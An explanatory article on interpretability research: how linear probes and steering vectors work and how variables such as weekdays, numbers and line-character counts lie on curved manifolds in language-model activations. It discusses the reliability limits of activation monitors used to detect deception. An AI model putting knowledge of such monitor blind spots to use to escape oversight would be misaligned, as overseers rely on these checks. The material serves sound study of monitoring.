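# Steering and monitoring variables encoded on manifolds rather than directions

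## Activations, linear probes and steering vectors

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms them in many steps, and uses the result to predict the next word. Activation monitoring means inspecting these numbers while the model runs to detect something such as deception or a harmful request, and activation steering means altering them to change what the model does. Most methods for both assume that a property corresponds to one direction in the space of possible activations, so that a weighted sum of the activations detects the property and adding a vector changes it. This assumption works well for many properties, but researchers have also found variables, such as the days of the week, whose values lie along a curve or surface, called a manifold. It is unclear how reliable the usual methods are for such variables, and several groups have proposed replacements.

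### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities for the next token.

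The vector is a running total called the residual stream. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, each block takes a linear projection of the residual stream as input and adds a linear projection of its result back to the stream. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) define the activation h at a given token and layer as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. In the models they study, h has several thousand entries.

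A single entry of h usually means little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, points out that nothing in the residual stream singles out the coordinate axes. A property can therefore lie along any direction, with a small share in each of thousands of entries, so the tools below work with directions rather than individual entries.

The additive design also makes intervention easy, because a vector added at layer 14 stays in the sum and reaches every later block. But the architecture doesn't determine whether a given concept lies along a direction, so experimenters have to test that on the trained model.

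### Reading with a linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries,

s = w·h + b,

and flags the input when s exceeds a threshold. The weights w define a direction, and b shifts the scale so that the threshold can sit at zero.

Take a toy model whose activations have two entries. Suppose that prompts with some property produce activations with mean (5, 4), and prompts without it produce activations with mean (1, 1). The difference of the means is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the direction from one class to the other is (0.8, 0.6). Along this direction the two means sit at 6.4 and 1.4. The midpoint is 3.9, which suggests the probe

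s = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ − 3.9.

The probe flags an activation of (6, 2), which scores 2.1, but not one of (1, 2), which scores −1.9. Raising the threshold above zero would produce fewer false alarms and more misses.

The probe discards everything perpendicular to w. The activations (6, 2) and (3, 6) both score 2.1, although they are 5 units apart, the same distance as between the class means. This is harmless as long as the perpendicular differences are unrelated to the property.

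The mean difference is rarely the best choice of w for detection, because it ignores how widely each class spreads. Suppose that within each class the first entry has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, independently. The Fisher discriminant multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which here means dividing each entry by its variance, and this gives the direction (1, 3). The class means lie 2.9 standard deviations apart along the mean difference and 3.6 apart along (1, 3), which is about 35 degrees away from it. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score separates them better than the Fisher discriminant. In practice people often fit w by logistic regression, which estimates the same direction in that idealised case.

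A trained probe uses whatever predicts the label. For example, if French text in the training data were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up gender (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*).

### Changing an activation by addition or removal

A steering vector is usually the raw difference of class means, v = μ₁ − μ₀, which is (4, 3) in the toy model. Additive steering replaces h by h + αv, where the experimenter chooses the strength α. A strength of 0.5 moves the unflagged activation (1, 2) to (3, 3.5), with a probe score of 0.6. A strength of 1 moves it to (5, 5), with a score of 3.1. Each unit of α raises the score by 5, wherever the activation started. Some implementations set the strength relative to the activation's length. Sadeghi and Becker add a‖h‖w, where w has length one, so that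 the same a means a comparable push in models whose activations differ greatly in size.

To suppress a property, one can instead remove the direction altogether. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, splits an activation into a component along a feature direction and a component perpendicular to it. Removal by projection keeps only the perpendicular component. With v̂ for the steering vector scaled to length one,

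h′ = h − (v̂·h)v̂.

The activation (6, 2) has a component of length 6.0 along v̂ = (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting 6.0 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (1.2, −1.6), whose component along v̂ is zero. Removal also sets this component to zero for every other activation. In this example, activations without the property have a mean component of 1.4 along v̂. Removal therefore deletes the information along v̂ but need not produce the value that an ordinary prompt without the property would produce.

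The length of v affects addition but not removal, which depends only on the line through v. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that the well-known work on a single refusal direction used one difference-of-means vector for both operations and counted both successes as evidence for the same thing. They accept both operations but complain that papers seldom state the separate assumptions each one rests on.

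The same paper shows that a probe and a steering vector are different mathematical objects, even when both are stored as arrays of equal size. Suppose the toy activations are rewritten in units that double the first entry. The steering vector changes from (4, 3) to (8, 3), but the probe weights must change from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.6) to keep the scores the same. The two arrays no longer point in the same direction, although the model has not changed. "The direction of a concept" is therefore an incomplete description unless it specifies whether the direction is for reading or for writing.

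Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this matters in real models. They built a continuous family of directions running from a covariance-adjusted one, like (1, 3) above, to the plain mean difference. They measured detection and steering along this family in Llama 3.1, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. For a fair comparison, they held constant how much each intervention disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered it best, and directions nearer the mean difference worked better for steering. The exact best direction for steering was much less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27 to 56%, but the gain shrank or vanished with matched texts for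 probing and steering.

### Why safety work uses these tools

Linear probes and steering vectors are used in large part because they need few resources. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only one weighted sum, whereas using a second language model as a monitor might double the compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports a saving of more than 10,000-fold, and its findings informed probes that Google DeepMind now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Braun notes that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

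Activations are also attractive because they contain intermediate results that may never appear in the model's output. A text-based monitor is limited to that output, which is poor evidence when the concern is deception. The advantage of using activations depends on correctly assuming how the model represents these results, and nearly all tools in use assume the linear representation hypothesis.

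### Three claims inside one hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from two in 2022, and found that a substantial fraction assume the hypothesis to justify a method instead of testing it. They distinguish a strong version, which says that all features are linear, from a weak version, which says that some are. Known counterexamples rule out the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can be dismissed as one of the features that aren't linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

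For monitoring and steering it helps more to split the hypothesis by what a user needs from it:

- Reading: one direction is enough to recover the variable's value from the activation.
- Changing: adding that direction changes the variable, as the model's behaviour shows.
- Amount: the further an activation lies along the direction, the more of the property there is.

Park and colleagues had already distinguished between measuring a concept with a probe, intervening on it by adding a vector, and representing it in its own subspace. They proved that, under suitable conditions, these three notions coincide if we replace the ordinary inner product with one that makes independently variable concepts perpendicular. In their theorems, the log-odds of a concept are linear in the activation, and adding more of the concept's vector always raises its probability without affecting independent concepts.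 However, as Lee and colleagues stress, the proof covers only the last layer. Probes and steering vectors tend to work best in the middle layers.

The claim about amount comes from a separate source, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), in which Chris Olah argued that a representation is linear if features combine by addition and scaling a feature's vector scales its intensity. He regarded the number of dimensions a feature has as secondary.

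In trained models, a probe can read a variable from the activations even when steering fails to change the model's behavior. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of failures in medical language models, describes this gap as documented across several domains. It cites tool-calling agents in which a probe reached an AUC of 99% (100% would be perfect separation) while the model still failed to act. Lee and colleagues explain that this is possible because a probe shows that information has formed in the activation, but not that later layers use it.

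A linear probe can fail because researchers trained it to read the wrong variable, even when the model encodes a closely related one linearly. The survey describes an example from OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear code, but linear probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%. Anyone who claims that a variable is encoded on a curved manifold has to rule out this kind of mistake.

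Other cases look more like a real mismatch between the concept and a linear tool. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined five families of factual concepts in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. All five scored above 0.7 on a measure based on a small neural network, but zero on a linear measure tied to the model's output projection. Steering with the difference of means had no effect in these cases. Braun studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the two classes were well separated along the steering vector and when individual example pairs differed in similar directions. He concludes that adding a constant vector is too simple for behaviours with nonlinear representations. This is plausible, but noisy or badly chosen examples could produce the same correlations.

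The claim about amount is probably the weakest of the three. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, as steering strength rose from 1 to 20, the expression of most personality traits peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while the coherence of the answers fell throughout. Some of the decline in expression may be trivial, since a nonsensical answer expresses no trait. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) provides a cleaner exception. Its results suggest that some features hold a coordinate or a trigonometric value along a direction. This value is readable, but a larger value means a different position, as with longitude, rather than a stronger presence of the feature.

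Most of this evidence concerns variables with two values, such as true and false or positive and negative. Park and colleagues restrict their definitions to binary concepts, and a difference-of-means vector needs exactly two classes. Two means always lie on a straight line, so a method built from them cannot show whether the variable's representation is curved. With seven weekdays or a scale of confidence, the mean activations for successive values may lie on a line or trace a curve. If they trace a curve, one direction may no longer recover the value, adding that direction may no longer move the model from one value to the next, and distance along it may no longer measure anything.

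## What it means for a variable to lie on a curved manifold

Let z be the value of a variable, such as the weekday that a sentence mentions. It contributes a vector s(z) to the activation, so that

h = s(z) + u,

where u stands for everything else the model stores at that token. The function s is the encoding map. As z runs through its values, s(z) traces a shape in activation space, and this shape is the manifold. The variable is linear in the narrow sense if the shape is a straight line, which means that s(z) = c + g(z)v for a fixed point c, a fixed direction v and a number g(z). It is curved if its values lie along a line or surface that bends.

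The simplest example is a circle, s(z) = (cos z, sin z). The angle z is the intrinsic coordinate, the number that fixes a position on the curve. The intrinsic dimension is the number of such coordinates, which is one for the circle. The smallest flat subspace that contains the circle is a plane, which has two dimensions. A curve that also rises and falls out of that plane needs a third dimension, although one coordinate still locates every point on it.

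Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a stricter version. They treat a variable as a set of values with distances between them, and assume that the encoding map is continuous and sends different values to different points. For any closed and bounded set of values, the manifold must have the same topology as the set. An interval gives a curve with two ends, a circle gives a closed loop, and seven separate values give seven separate points. In GPT-2 small, they isolated the part of the activation that encodes years of the twentieth century and found an open, winding curve. The order of the years along the curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their calendar order.

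An open curve can bend and still advance steadily in one direction, as (z, z²) does along its first axis, but a closed loop can't because it returns to its starting point.

Straight-line distance is also misleading on a curve because it cuts across the bend. Modell and colleagues assume that, for nearby values, the cosine of the angle between two representations is a decreasing function g(d²) of the squared distance d between the values. For unit vectors, ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2cos, and g(0) = 1, so a small change d in the variable moves the representation by about √(−2g′(0))·d. Adding up these small steps gives a length along the manifold that is proportional to the distance between values. Their checks on colours, years and dates support the assumption.

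### What a curved variable is not

A representation can occupy several dimensions without being curved. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) used pairs of antonyms to build 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in Llama models. It then used principal component analysis to find the directions that account for most of the variance among the axes. Three components explained over 45% of the variance in a model with 3 billion parameters and over 33% in one with 70 billion, compared with about 9% if the axes were mutually perpendicular. The axes are therefore concentrated in a small flat subspace, but each is still a straight line. Steering a word along one axis also shifted the model's ratings of it on the others, roughly in proportion to how closely the axes aligned, so side effects of steering are not evidence of curvature.

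*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether a feature needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts. A circle is irreducible because, however we rotate the axes, knowing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possibilities for the vertical one. Engels and colleagues still call their circles linear in a broad sense, because the circles lie in a flat subspace. This agrees with Olah's view that the number of dimensions is secondary, so a curved variable contradicts only the narrower versions of the linear representation hypothesis.

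A cone of directions, which researchers have proposed for refusal, is a set of directions together with all their positive multiples. Every direction in such a cone is supposed to express the same property, whereas changing direction on a curved variable changes its value. The two are easy to confuse because a curved variable also forms a cone when its strength varies. Engels and colleagues found this for weekdays, where the angle gives the day and the distance from the tip gives the intensity.

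Unordered categories, such as dog breeds, may form separate clusters rather than a curve. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, so a good fit alone proves little, and the order of the points is better evidence. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) computed the shortest closed tour through the mean activations of the seven weekdays. The tour followed calendar order in every case they fitted. Seven points can be ordered around a loop in 360 ways, ignoring direction, so a random arrangement would have a 1 in 360 chance of matching the calendar in each case.

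A linear probe cannot compute the exclusive-or of two features, even when both features are linear. Suppose that each feature takes the value 0 or 1, and that a monitor should flag inputs in which exactly one is present. A linear score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b would have to be positive at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no such score exists. With a product term, the score h₁ + h₂ − 2h₁h₂ equals 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. The success of a polynomial probe, which also scores products of entries, therefore does not show that a variable is curved.

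Finally, in capacity theory, a method from computational neuroscience, "manifold" means the cloud of all points that share a label, whatever its shape. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) tracks these clouds while models work through nested logical expressions that include exclusive-or. Its measure is 2/N\*, where N\* is the number of random dimensions needed to separate the "true" cloud from the "false" one with a flat boundary. In Ministral 3 8B, the measure for a sub-expression peaked just before the model wrote its answer and then fell quickly. This result is about how easily the two labels can be separated, and would make sense even if neither cloud lay on a curved surface.

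### Weekdays on a circle

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations rebuilt from one group lay on a circle with the days in calendar order, and those rebuilt from another group did the same for the months.

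They then tested the circle on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". To locate it, they fitted a linear map from the activation at the weekday token to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α is the day's number. They replaced that point with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as strongly as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt with the other day. In Mistral, they also moved the activation to other positions inside and outside the circle. The answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle is the intrinsic coordinate.

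GPT-2 has the circle too but solves only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so having a circle doesn't establish that a model can calculate with it. The shape also isn't exactly a circle. Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's representations of the days and months in three dimensions and found that both loops bend back and forth along the third dimension, which a two-dimensional plot hides.

### Numbers on a helix

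Whole numbers have a more elaborate layout. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They model the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix times the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The list has nine entries, although one of them, sin(2πa/2), is zero for every whole number a. The intrinsic dimension is still one, since a determines every entry. Without the first entry, which is linear in a, the curve would close up after 100 steps. The linear term stretches it into an open curve, which the paper calls a generalised helix.

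Using several periods separates numbers that would be close together on a single line. Going from 37 to 38 changes the angle by 3.6 degrees on the circle of period 100, but by 36 degrees on the circle of period 10 and 180 degrees on the circle of period 2. The numbers 37 and 47 have the same angles on the circles of the three short periods, but differ in the linear term and on the circle of period 100. Adding numbers amounts to adding their angles. On the circle of period 10, 37 is at 252 degrees and 25 is at 180 degrees. These add up to 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees. That is the angle for 2, the last digit of 37 + 25 = 62.

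To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for a, and measured how much the score of the correct answer for a + b rose. It rose by 7.21 with the helix, compared with 8.34 for the true activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The best nine principal components gave 6.13, so the helix does more than compress the activation. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no causal relevance. However, the principal components beat the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, which suggests that the formula is incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the step at which the model combines the two angles.

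### The character counter

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents the most detailed case, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to work out how many characters are in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. Its input is tokens, without character counts.

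Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped a collection of prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters, then averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, and in these six dimensions the averages formed a single twisting open curve. A linear probe nevertheless predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so an analyst who ran only the probe would have concluded that the count lies along one line.

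Removing the six-dimensional subspace harmed Haiku's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. For a finer test, the researchers used a 42-character line with a 50-character limit, where the next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit. They subtracted the average activation for the true character count and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they confined the edit to that subspace.

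Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, compare the count with the width. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a query and each earlier token's activation by another to get a key. The larger the inner product of the query and a key, the more information the head copies from that key's token.

1. The token that ends the previous line carries the line width k, laid out on a curve of its own. The current token carries the character count i.
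2. In the residual stream the two curves are only weakly aligned. The cosine between a count and a width reaches at most about 0.25, when the two are equal.
3. The head's query and key matrices rotate one curve against the other, so that count i lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, k = i + ε.
4. The inner product therefore peaks when about ε characters remain. The head then attends to the earlier line break, and its output signals that the end of the line is near.

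A circle is enough to show why this works. If count i lies at angle ωi and width k at angle ωk, and the head rotates the count by a further ωε, their inner product is cos(ω(k − i − ε)). This depends only on the difference between width and count, and is largest when k − i = ε, so the same head works for any line width as long as the angles don't wrap around. If count and width were single numbers on a line, the inner product would be a multiple of i × k, which rises with both and doesn't peak at a particular difference.

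A single attention head can't clearly distinguish every number of remaining characters. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a head with similar outputs for 5 and 17. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions that covers the whole range evenly. Late in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

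### Why a network would bend a variable

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curvature by the need to keep many values apart. A straight line would need only one dimension, but if 150 counts sat on it at equal distances, either the steps would be tiny or the largest count would need a very long vector. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before each block, which leaves only the direction, and all points on a straight ray from the origin have the same direction. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would keep the counts apart but use 150 dimensions.

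A bent curve is a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping neighbouring values far apart. On a circle of radius one, 150 evenly spaced counts lie 0.042 apart. If we use four dimensions and split the squared length equally between this circle and a second one that turns ten times as fast, the vectors still have length one, but neighbouring counts are 0.30 apart, about seven times as far. Counts that coincide on the fast circle are still separated on the slow one. The number helix has the same design.

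When a model packs many values into few dimensions, the similarity between their vectors no longer falls steadily as the values get further apart. In Haiku, the vectors for two counts are similar if the counts are close, point in partly opposite directions if they are further apart, and become somewhat similar again beyond that. These ripples in similarity don't depend on anything specific to language. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced them in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled all the others.

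Modell and colleagues offer another reason for the curvature: it lets the linear operation at the start of the next block compute more functions of the variable. If z lies along a straight line, a threshold on a linear score can pick out high values or low values, but not the middle. If the model stores (z, z²), the score z − z² is largest at z = 0.5, so a threshold on it selects the middle range. With enough dimensions, a curve can make every polynomial in z up to a chosen degree available as a weighted sum of its coordinates.

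Neither argument explains why weekdays in particular form a loop. Several papers, including *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, propose that the loop comes from the training data. Suppose that how often two weekdays occur together depends only on the number of days between them. Each row in the table of similarities between days is then the previous row shifted by one place. The main patterns of variation in any such table are sines and cosines, as Gurnee and colleagues note in their analysis of ripples. If the slowest sine and cosine account for most of the variation, the best two-dimensional summary puts the seven days on a circle. The premise is idealised because people write differently about weekends, which may explain some of the distortion in real weekday loops. If this explanation is right, a loop can form without serving any computational purpose, which would fit the case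 of GPT-2.

*The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, claims more broadly that curved geometry mirrors the structure of the world. The statistical account supports the weaker claim that the geometry mirrors regularities in text.

### Many directions instead of a curve

One argument for the linear view is that many overlapping directions can describe the same activations without a curve. The character counter supports this. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary features for the count, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their weighted sum closely reproduces the curve, with slight kinks near the feature vectors. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as equivalent.

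The equivalence holds only if the list of directions comes with a rule about which ones occur together. Ten unrestricted directions would also allow an activation that signals 40 and 120 characters at once, which is not a valid count. The rule that only neighbouring directions are active, with one fading out as the next fades in, describes the curve. Directions have an advantage for discovery, since a dictionary can be learned without knowing which variable to look for. The team made little progress with probes until they used the features to identify which quantities the model tracks. But the curve explains the rotation in the attention heads far more simply than a table of interactions between features. Whether dictionary methods can recover such curves automatically is an open question, which Goodfire addresses in one part of its series.

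### Curves fitted through clusters

Researchers observe activations for finitely many values and fit a curve through them. The days of the week are the extreme case, with only seven values. Engels and colleagues found that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, but that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the activation towards the previous day. They took this shift as a sign that the circle through the seven clusters might represent continuous time.

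Gupta and colleagues tested this idea in Llama 3.1 8B and found little support for it. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to clock times. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation with time of day lay outside the plane of the ring. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation usually moved towards the centre and stayed near the angle of one of the days, rather than taking an angle between them.

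In ordinary web text, the days at first seemed widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters. Context mostly shifts all seven days together, which is the assumption behind the formula h = s(z) + u. When the researchers steered around the ring at an early layer, the model's behaviour also changed in steps rather than smoothly.

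These results fit the definition by Modell and colleagues, in which seven separate values should give seven separate points. The days are arranged in circular order, but the arcs between them are interpolated. A monitor could use the ring to read which day the model represents, but reading a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday as Monday evening would be a mistake.

This verdict doesn't extend to every curve. Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, and they point out that a variable with discrete values is especially likely to look discrete. Character counts are discrete too, but there are 150 of them and the model doesn't separate neighbouring counts cleanly. Probes for the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters, and with so much overlap, a smooth curve is a much better approximation here. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that numbers left out of the fit for the number helix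 continued the same pattern when projected onto the helix's subspace, a check that is hardly possible with only seven weekdays.

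## How to tell whether a model uses a curved variable

A plot in which the weekdays form a ring doesn't show whether another shape would fit the activations equally well, whether position on the ring tracks the weekday on new inputs, or whether the model uses that position to compute its answer. Monitoring mainly requires that the position track the weekday. Steering also requires that the model use the position, because changing a coordinate that no later layer reads has no effect.

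Principal component analysis, which researchers often try first, can easily miss the structure because a variable may account for only a small part of the variation in the activations. The methods below use labels to look for the variable directly.

### Comparing candidate shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turn the question of structure into a competition between shapes. Their method works as follows:

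1. Label each input with the value y of the variable. A date, for example, becomes a fraction of the year between 0 and 1.
2. Choose a candidate shape and write down the distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) that any two values would have on it.
3. Find the matrix W that projects the activations into three dimensions so that the distances between projected points match d as closely as possible. W minimises the sum over all pairs of (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d²)².
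4. On inputs left out of the fit, compute the stress S, which is the sum of (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − d)² divided by the sum of d².
5. Repeat this for the other shapes and compare their stress. The lowest is best.

1 January and 31 December are as far apart as two dates can be on a straight line, but they are close together on a circle, where the distance between two labels that differ by δ is 2 sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ)). The candidate shapes were a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two versions of a circle, and a set of equally distant clusters.

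Tiblias and colleagues tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a date, duration or time for each of three people and asked a question such as who was born first. One of two versions of a circle fitted dates best in seven models, and the other fitted best in the eighth. A logarithmic line fitted durations best in all eight, but this may be an artefact, because the durations in the prompts were spaced logarithmically.

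The shape also depended on the question. When the same kind of prompt asked who was born in a particular season, clusters fitted best in all eight models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the layout was still circular at the token that stated the date, and the clusters appeared at the end of the prompt. A curve fitted at one token position may therefore be absent at another in the same prompt.

The shape that scores highest can still fit badly. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher is better. The circle also scored highest for the time of day in seven models, but the best scores there were only 1.1 to 1.5, compared with 2.1 to 3.3 for dates. As a baseline, they fitted a line to durations with randomly shuffled labels and got about 0.5, compared with 2.2 to 2.6 with the true labels.

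Scores for different shapes were often so close that the researchers needed repeated cross-validation and 500 rounds of resampling to choose the best fit. The researchers suggest that models may hold several valid layouts at once. With the number helix, for example, W could keep either the linear term or one of the circles, depending on the candidate shape, so a line and a circle could both fit well even though neither is the whole shape. The method can also only test shapes that someone has proposed.

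### Learning the shape from the data

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, does not choose the manifold's shape in advance. Superposition means that the vectors for different concepts add up in the same activation, as in h = s(z) + u. The aim is to recover s(z) without knowing u.

An ordinary regression probe has a fixed target, such as the year z in which a song came out, and looks for weights that make w·h + b close to z. Modell's Manifold Probe also learns the target. It looks for a function f and weights w that minimise the sum of

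(f(zᵢ) − w·hᵢ − b)²

plus penalties for large weights and for an f that bends sharply. Since f = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution, f must have a mean of zero and a variance of one. After finding the best such function, the probe looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. A second regression then finds the vector uₖ with which each function fₖ enters the activation. The estimated manifold is f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + …, with as many terms as the activations can predict.

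When z is encoded as the circle (cos z, sin z), no weighted sum of the two coordinates equals z around the whole circle. But cos z and sin z are each weighted sums of the coordinates, so the Manifold Probe can find both and reconstruct the circle from them.

Modell applied it to Llama 2 7B with two data sets, one of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and one of 17,381 places in the United States. Half of each set was held out for testing. For release dates, the most predictable function was almost the year itself, so an ordinary linear probe had already found the main part. Modell's probe also found other functions of the year. After these were rotated to make them easier to interpret, five roughly separated the decades, with test R² values between 0.34 and 0.44. For places, the best function was more predictable than latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated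 functions picked out individual states.

These tests on held-out data help answer the second question, whether position follows the variable, but they can't rule out that it follows something closely correlated with the variable instead. Modell's theory assumes that the value z is independent of everything else in the activation, and release dates may well violate this assumption. If the 1950s works include many westerns, a function that seems to pick out the 1950s may partly pick out westerns. Matched texts that differ only in the variable are a better check, such as the web excerpts in which Gupta and colleagues replaced one weekday with another. The Manifold Probe also needs a lot of data. Modell estimates tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, unless one first reduces the number of dimensions.

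### How a sparse autoencoder can hide a curve

Both methods require someone to name the variable and label the inputs. Sparse autoencoders don't, but they tend to cut a curve into pieces.

This happens because training penalizes active dictionary vectors. Suppose the variable lies on a circle of radius one and only one vector may be active at a time. With twelve vectors spaced 30 degrees apart, every point on the circle is within 15 degrees of one of them. The reconstruction misses by at most sin 15° = 0.26 and loses about 2% of the squared length on average. Describing the circle by its two coordinates would lose nothing, but almost every point would then need two active vectors. If the penalty is high enough, training favors the twelve vectors, and a larger dictionary can divide the circle even more finely.

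Someone who inspects the dictionary one vector at a time then sees twelve separate categories, with nothing to show which ones are adjacent. Each vector covers only one stretch of the curve, so a monitor that tracks a single vector misses the rest of the variable's range. Neighbouring vectors in this example have a cosine similarity of 0.87, and Engels and colleagues used this kind of similarity to group vectors and reassemble the weekday circle. Grouping by similarity is probably less reliable for a tightly packed curve like the character counter, where the vectors for distant counts can be more similar than those for counts a moderate distance apart.

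### Swapping a coordinate between inputs

A crude way to test whether a model uses a variable is to add noise to the part of the activation thought to encode it. Tiblias and colleagues did this in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, at the token that stated the date. Noise in only two dimensions found by their method lowered the model's accuracy, while noise in randomly chosen subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model relies on those two dimensions, but it would rely on them just as much if the dates lay along a straight line, so the result is little evidence about whether the model uses the curve.

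Modell also steered the model towards a chosen year. For 1,400 works, he added 100 times the manifold's vector for a target year to the activation at the end of the title, then measured how likely the model was to name a year within two years of the target. The interventions raised this probability, most at layers 8 and 14, but had no effect from layer 20 onwards. This is evidence that the vectors influence the answer in the intended way. However, the activation still contains the original year, and a multiplier of 100 probably moves it far from the fitted curve, so the result doesn't show that the model normally reads the year from the activation's position on the curve.

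An interchange intervention is more specific, since it replaces the model's own value with one that the model computed for another input. Suppose that the base prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the source prompt is "Four days from Friday is". The experimenter copies only the weekday coordinate from the source into the base and lets the model finish. There are three informative outcomes:

- Wednesday means that the swap had no effect.
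- Sunday, two days after Friday, means that the swap changed the day and left the rest of the calculation alone.
- Tuesday, four days after Friday, means that the swap carried the number of days across as well.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the answer the hypothesis predicts, in this case Sunday. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory behind such tests as a safeguard against "just-so" stories about networks. In that theory, a network implements an algorithm if corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects.

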